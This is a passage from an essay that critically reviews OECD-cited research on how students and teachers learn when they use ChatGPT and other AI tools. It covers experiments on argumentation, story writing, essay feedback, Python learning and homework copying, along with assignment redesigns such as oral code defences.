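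The ChatGPT groups improved more in argumentation. They supported their claims with more facts and benefited from objections ChatGPT raised. They also gave themselves higher ratings for awareness of critical thinking and tendency to collaborate. How much students benefited depended on their prompts and their command of English. Bui and colleagues found similar results in Viet Nam.

The search-engine groups did much the same activities, so extra lessons or group work alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But if ChatGPT supplied facts and objections for a speech, a better speech may reflect that help rather than the students' skill. The overview mentions no later speech that students prepared without ChatGPT. Students' ratings of their own critical thinking are even weaker evidence, because people who practise with a chatbot can misjudge what they have learned.

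The study also does not test the OECD's claim about purpose, because every group had the script. It shows that ChatGPT can be more useful than a search engine in a well-planned activity, but not that the planning made it useful.

### Better stories and better essays

The OECD warns against treating better work as evidence of learning, but some of the studies it cites favourably measured only the work. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal begin their case for ordinary chatbots with an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask an AI for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Readers found the stories by people who could ask for AI ideas more creative and better written, but no funnier.

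In the overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal argue that the benefits did not come from offloading, because everyone wrote the story without AI. But each idea was three sentences long, enough to settle much of the plot of an eight-sentence story. In a creative writing class, inventing the plot may be what students are supposed to practise.

Like the higher practice scores in Türkiye, these results measure how well people did with AI help. To find out whether the ideas had taught people anything, researchers would have to ask them to write another story without AI. The AI-assisted stories were also more alike, which the OECD acknowledges as a possible drawback.

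JeepyTA, an AI teaching assistant developed by Ryan Baker and colleagues, raises a similar problem. It gives students feedback on essays based on their instructor's criteria. According to the OECD overview, the share of students who got top grades rose from about 64% to 95% with this feedback.

Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal accurately describe this as better revision, but it doesn't show that students would write the next essay better without JeepyTA. Students in the Chinese essay experiment also improved their essays most with ChatGPT, yet learned no more about the subject than those who revised alone. When 95% of a class gets the top grade, a teacher can learn little from the grade about what each student can do.

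JeepyTA also had a different kind of benefit, which was faster replies. Students waited about 2 hours instead of 7, which could help them continue with their work, whether or not they learned more from the replies than they would have from a person's.

### Feedback from AI and from teachers

In chapter 2 of the OECD volume, Gašević and Yan report a meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues, which found across 41 studies that students made similar learning gains from AI feedback and human feedback. The meta-analysis covered older forms of AI as well as chatbots.

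Feedback is less likely than a complete solution to replace a student's effort, because the student has already made an attempt. But it can still replace the effort of revising if the chatbot rewrites a paragraph that lacks evidence instead of pointing out the problem and leaving the student to find some.

Dai and colleagues compared feedback from GPT-4 and human tutors on students' written work. GPT-4 gave advice on learning strategies in 97% of cases, compared with about 80% for the tutors. Neither often helped students monitor their own learning, a skill students risk neglecting when they let a chatbot judge their work. GPT-4 gave this help in 17% of cases and the tutors in 11%.

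Students must also trust feedback enough to act on it. Nazaretsky and colleagues found that students preferred AI feedback when they didn't know where it came from, but trusted human feedback more once they knew. In a Java programming course, Er and colleagues found that students who got feedback from an instructor improved more than those who got it from AI.

The OECD recommends that AI draft feedback and teachers check it. The case for this depends more on students' trust than on their results, since the average gains were similar. If students come to trust AI feedback more, a teacher's check will still catch errors but may do less to persuade students to use the feedback.

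### Replacing or complementing one's own work

Students decide what to type, even when a teacher has a purpose in mind. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, distinguish between students who use a chatbot to replace their own work, for example by asking for the solution to an exercise, and those who use it to complement their work, for example by asking what a function does.

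Lehmann and colleagues ran two experiments at a German university, mostly with students who had never programmed in Python. Students had 45 minutes to learn the basics, and the researchers gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. Everyone took a 20-question test without ChatGPT before and after, and earned a euro for each question they solved in the final test.

The system Gašević and Yan call a "ChatGPT-based tutor" was an ordinary chatbot that would solve any exercise on request, so the results belong with the evidence on general-purpose chatbots.

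The laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting in the first experiment. This was an accident, and the researchers repeated the experiment with copying allowed:

| | Copying blocked (107 students) | Copying allowed (69 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises solved while learning: ChatGPT, control | 16.3, 15.1 | 18.0, 14.3 |
| Gain between tests: ChatGPT, control | 5.4, 4.8 | 5.0, 4.2 |
| Messages asking for solutions | 42% | 64% |
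| Messages asking for explanations | 31% | 18% |

ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on learning in either experiment. When students could copy, they solved more exercises with ChatGPT and asked it for solutions more often, so a small inconvenience, such as being unable to copy, may change how students use a chatbot. However, the experiments took place three weeks apart with different students.

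In the combined results of the two experiments, students who used ChatGPT to replace their own work tended to have a shallower understanding, while those who used it to complement their work tended to have a deeper one. ChatGPT also helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. These findings are less certain than the main result because students chose how to use ChatGPT and the researchers looked for these patterns only after the experiments.

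### Learning a programming tool at work

Experienced programmers face the same choice when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people who knew Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

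The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (0.74 standard deviations). The paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without in its summary, although its chart shows about 65% without. The AI group took about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

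The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably gave them more practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant and identified six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
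| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Those who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI. The highest score comes from two people, who may have been unusually good at programming or keen to learn. The table is a reason to run an experiment that assigns people to these ways of working, because it can't show whether they caused the differences in scores.

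People who had AI find their errors scored low, which fits a condition the OECD attaches to JeepyTA. Its developers offer debugging help only in courses where programming is not the learning goal.

Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which would have encouraged some people to copy. Students doing homework late at night may feel similar pressure to rush, and a teacher who wants them to learn from a chatbot should avoid adding to it.

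### The order the OECD recommends

The OECD does not say whether its recommended order (no generative AI, then educational tools, then general-purpose chatbots) applies to a student's whole schooling, to each topic or to each task. Young children might wait years before using ChatGPT if the order applies to their whole schooling, while a student could outline an essay alone and use ChatGPT the same evening if it applies to each task.

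The OECD overview is less strict. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal write that AI tools "could be used at any stage of the educational process" if they are well designed or serve a sound pedagogical purpose, but still want students to acquire and demonstrate foundational skills without general-purpose chatbots.

The Nigerian trial is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading, because its students used a general-purpose chatbot without first using an educational one and their English still improved. The trial fits better if the order applies to each topic, since the sessions covered material from the students' regular lessons.

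Some evidence supports teaching the basics first. In Nigeria, students with better earlier marks gained more, and in the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, ChatGPT helped students with more prior knowledge. But none of these researchers compared different orders. Researchers could do so by having some classes start a topic without AI and others with a chatbot, then testing them all without AI some weeks later.

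The OECD also asks governments to give all students adequate devices, internet connections and digital resources. This would help students who can't use the tools now, but it may not close the learning gap, because better-off students gained more even in a Nigerian programme that provided the computers.

The OECD also recommends that governments support research on whether educational tools work, set clear expectations for their privacy, safety and suitability for students' ages, and encourage developers to create them with teachers and students.

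### The same risk for teachers

In the OECD overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal warn that teachers who leave too many tasks to AI may stop developing professionally and harm their relationships with students. The OECD's 2024 survey of teachers found that, among lower secondary teachers who used AI, 68% used it to learn about or summarise a topic and 64% to generate lesson plans.

The benefit of chatbots for teachers is easier to measure than the risk. In a trial in 68 English secondary schools, teachers who received guidance on using ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week planning, compared with 82 minutes for the other teachers. Their lesson plans and resources were no worse. By the OECD's standard, this result measures performance. It doesn't show how well teachers would plan after a year of relying on ChatGPT.

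In chapter 7, Cukurova distinguishes three ways of sharing work with AI. For a lesson plan, they might look like this:

- Replacement: the AI writes the plan.
- Complementarity: the AI drafts the plan, and the teacher selects and edits.
- Augmentation: the teacher and the AI criticise and improve each other's suggestions.

Cukurova favours augmentation because it could improve the teacher's skill as well as the plan. But according to the overview, developers have yet to build tools that can challenge a teacher's poor decisions, so for now teachers have to do most of the criticism themselves.

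The time savings may also be smaller than they appear. Selwyn and colleagues interviewed teachers in Sweden and Australia, who described doing a lot of work to check and fix what AI produced. Gašević and Yan point out that people estimate their own time poorly. They put more trust in usage records from India, where an AI planning tool reduced planning time and teachers' stress.

The OECD volume provides little direct evidence that teachers lose skills by using AI, so its warning is mainly inferred from research on students. The risk is probably greatest for new teachers, because having AI draft their lessons takes away practice in deciding what to teach and anticipating students' mistakes. Teachers who have already planned hundreds of lessons lose little by having AI draft one. The Tutor CoPilot trial found that the tool improved tutors' teaching, but it did not test how they taught after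 losing access to it.

### Students working alone at home

The favourable results from Nigeria and Indonesia depended on prompts, training, partners or scripts. The Nigerian programme took place after school, but in a computer lab with a teacher. At home, students may have none of this support, and nothing prevents them from copying.

Lehmann and colleagues also studied homework, but Gašević and Yan report only the laboratory results. In spring 2023, 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university had three days to complete each assignment. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's solutions to the same question.

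Students whose earlier answers resembled ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. To check whether ChatGPT was the cause, the researchers used its outages, when students had to work without it. They estimated that each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later grades by about 6 points out of 100, compared with an answer entirely unlike ChatGPT's.

The size of this effect is doubtful because, taken literally, it means that copying ten answers would lower a student's score on every later question by 60 points. The grades also came from further homework, not a supervised exam. But the direction of the effect is consistent with the Chinese county study, in which students' homework marks rose while their exam scores fell.

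What students use AI for at home also matters, but it is hard to know. In PISA 2025, students who used AI weekly to help them learn scored about as well as non-users, while those who drafted text with it scored lower. A teacher can suggest good prompts but cannot tell from a finished assignment whether a student used them.

### Assignments that require an explanation

Teachers can respond by changing what they ask students to do with their homework. The OECD overview describes how Kosar and colleagues redesigned a programming course for beginners in three ways:

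- They changed the homework so that a chatbot could not complete it directly.
- They had students defend their code orally in lab sessions and answer questions about how it worked.
- They replaced the mid-term exams with paper exams on concepts.

Students with and without access to AI then had similar learning outcomes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the redesign prevented harm. The OECD reports no comparison with the old course, where the two groups might also have done equally well.

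Setting homework that chatbots cannot complete was more realistic in 2024 than it is now, because chatbots have become much better at programming. Oral questions and paper exams don't depend on what a chatbot can do. Paper exams alone may not be enough, since students in Türkiye and China copied answers even though they faced regular exams without AI.

An oral defence is more closely linked to the homework, because students know they will have to explain the answer they hand in. A student could still have ChatGPT write the program, but would then have to study it well enough to answer questions about it. The main drawback is time. At ten minutes per student, a class of 30 takes five hours per assignment, so many teachers could question only a few students each time.
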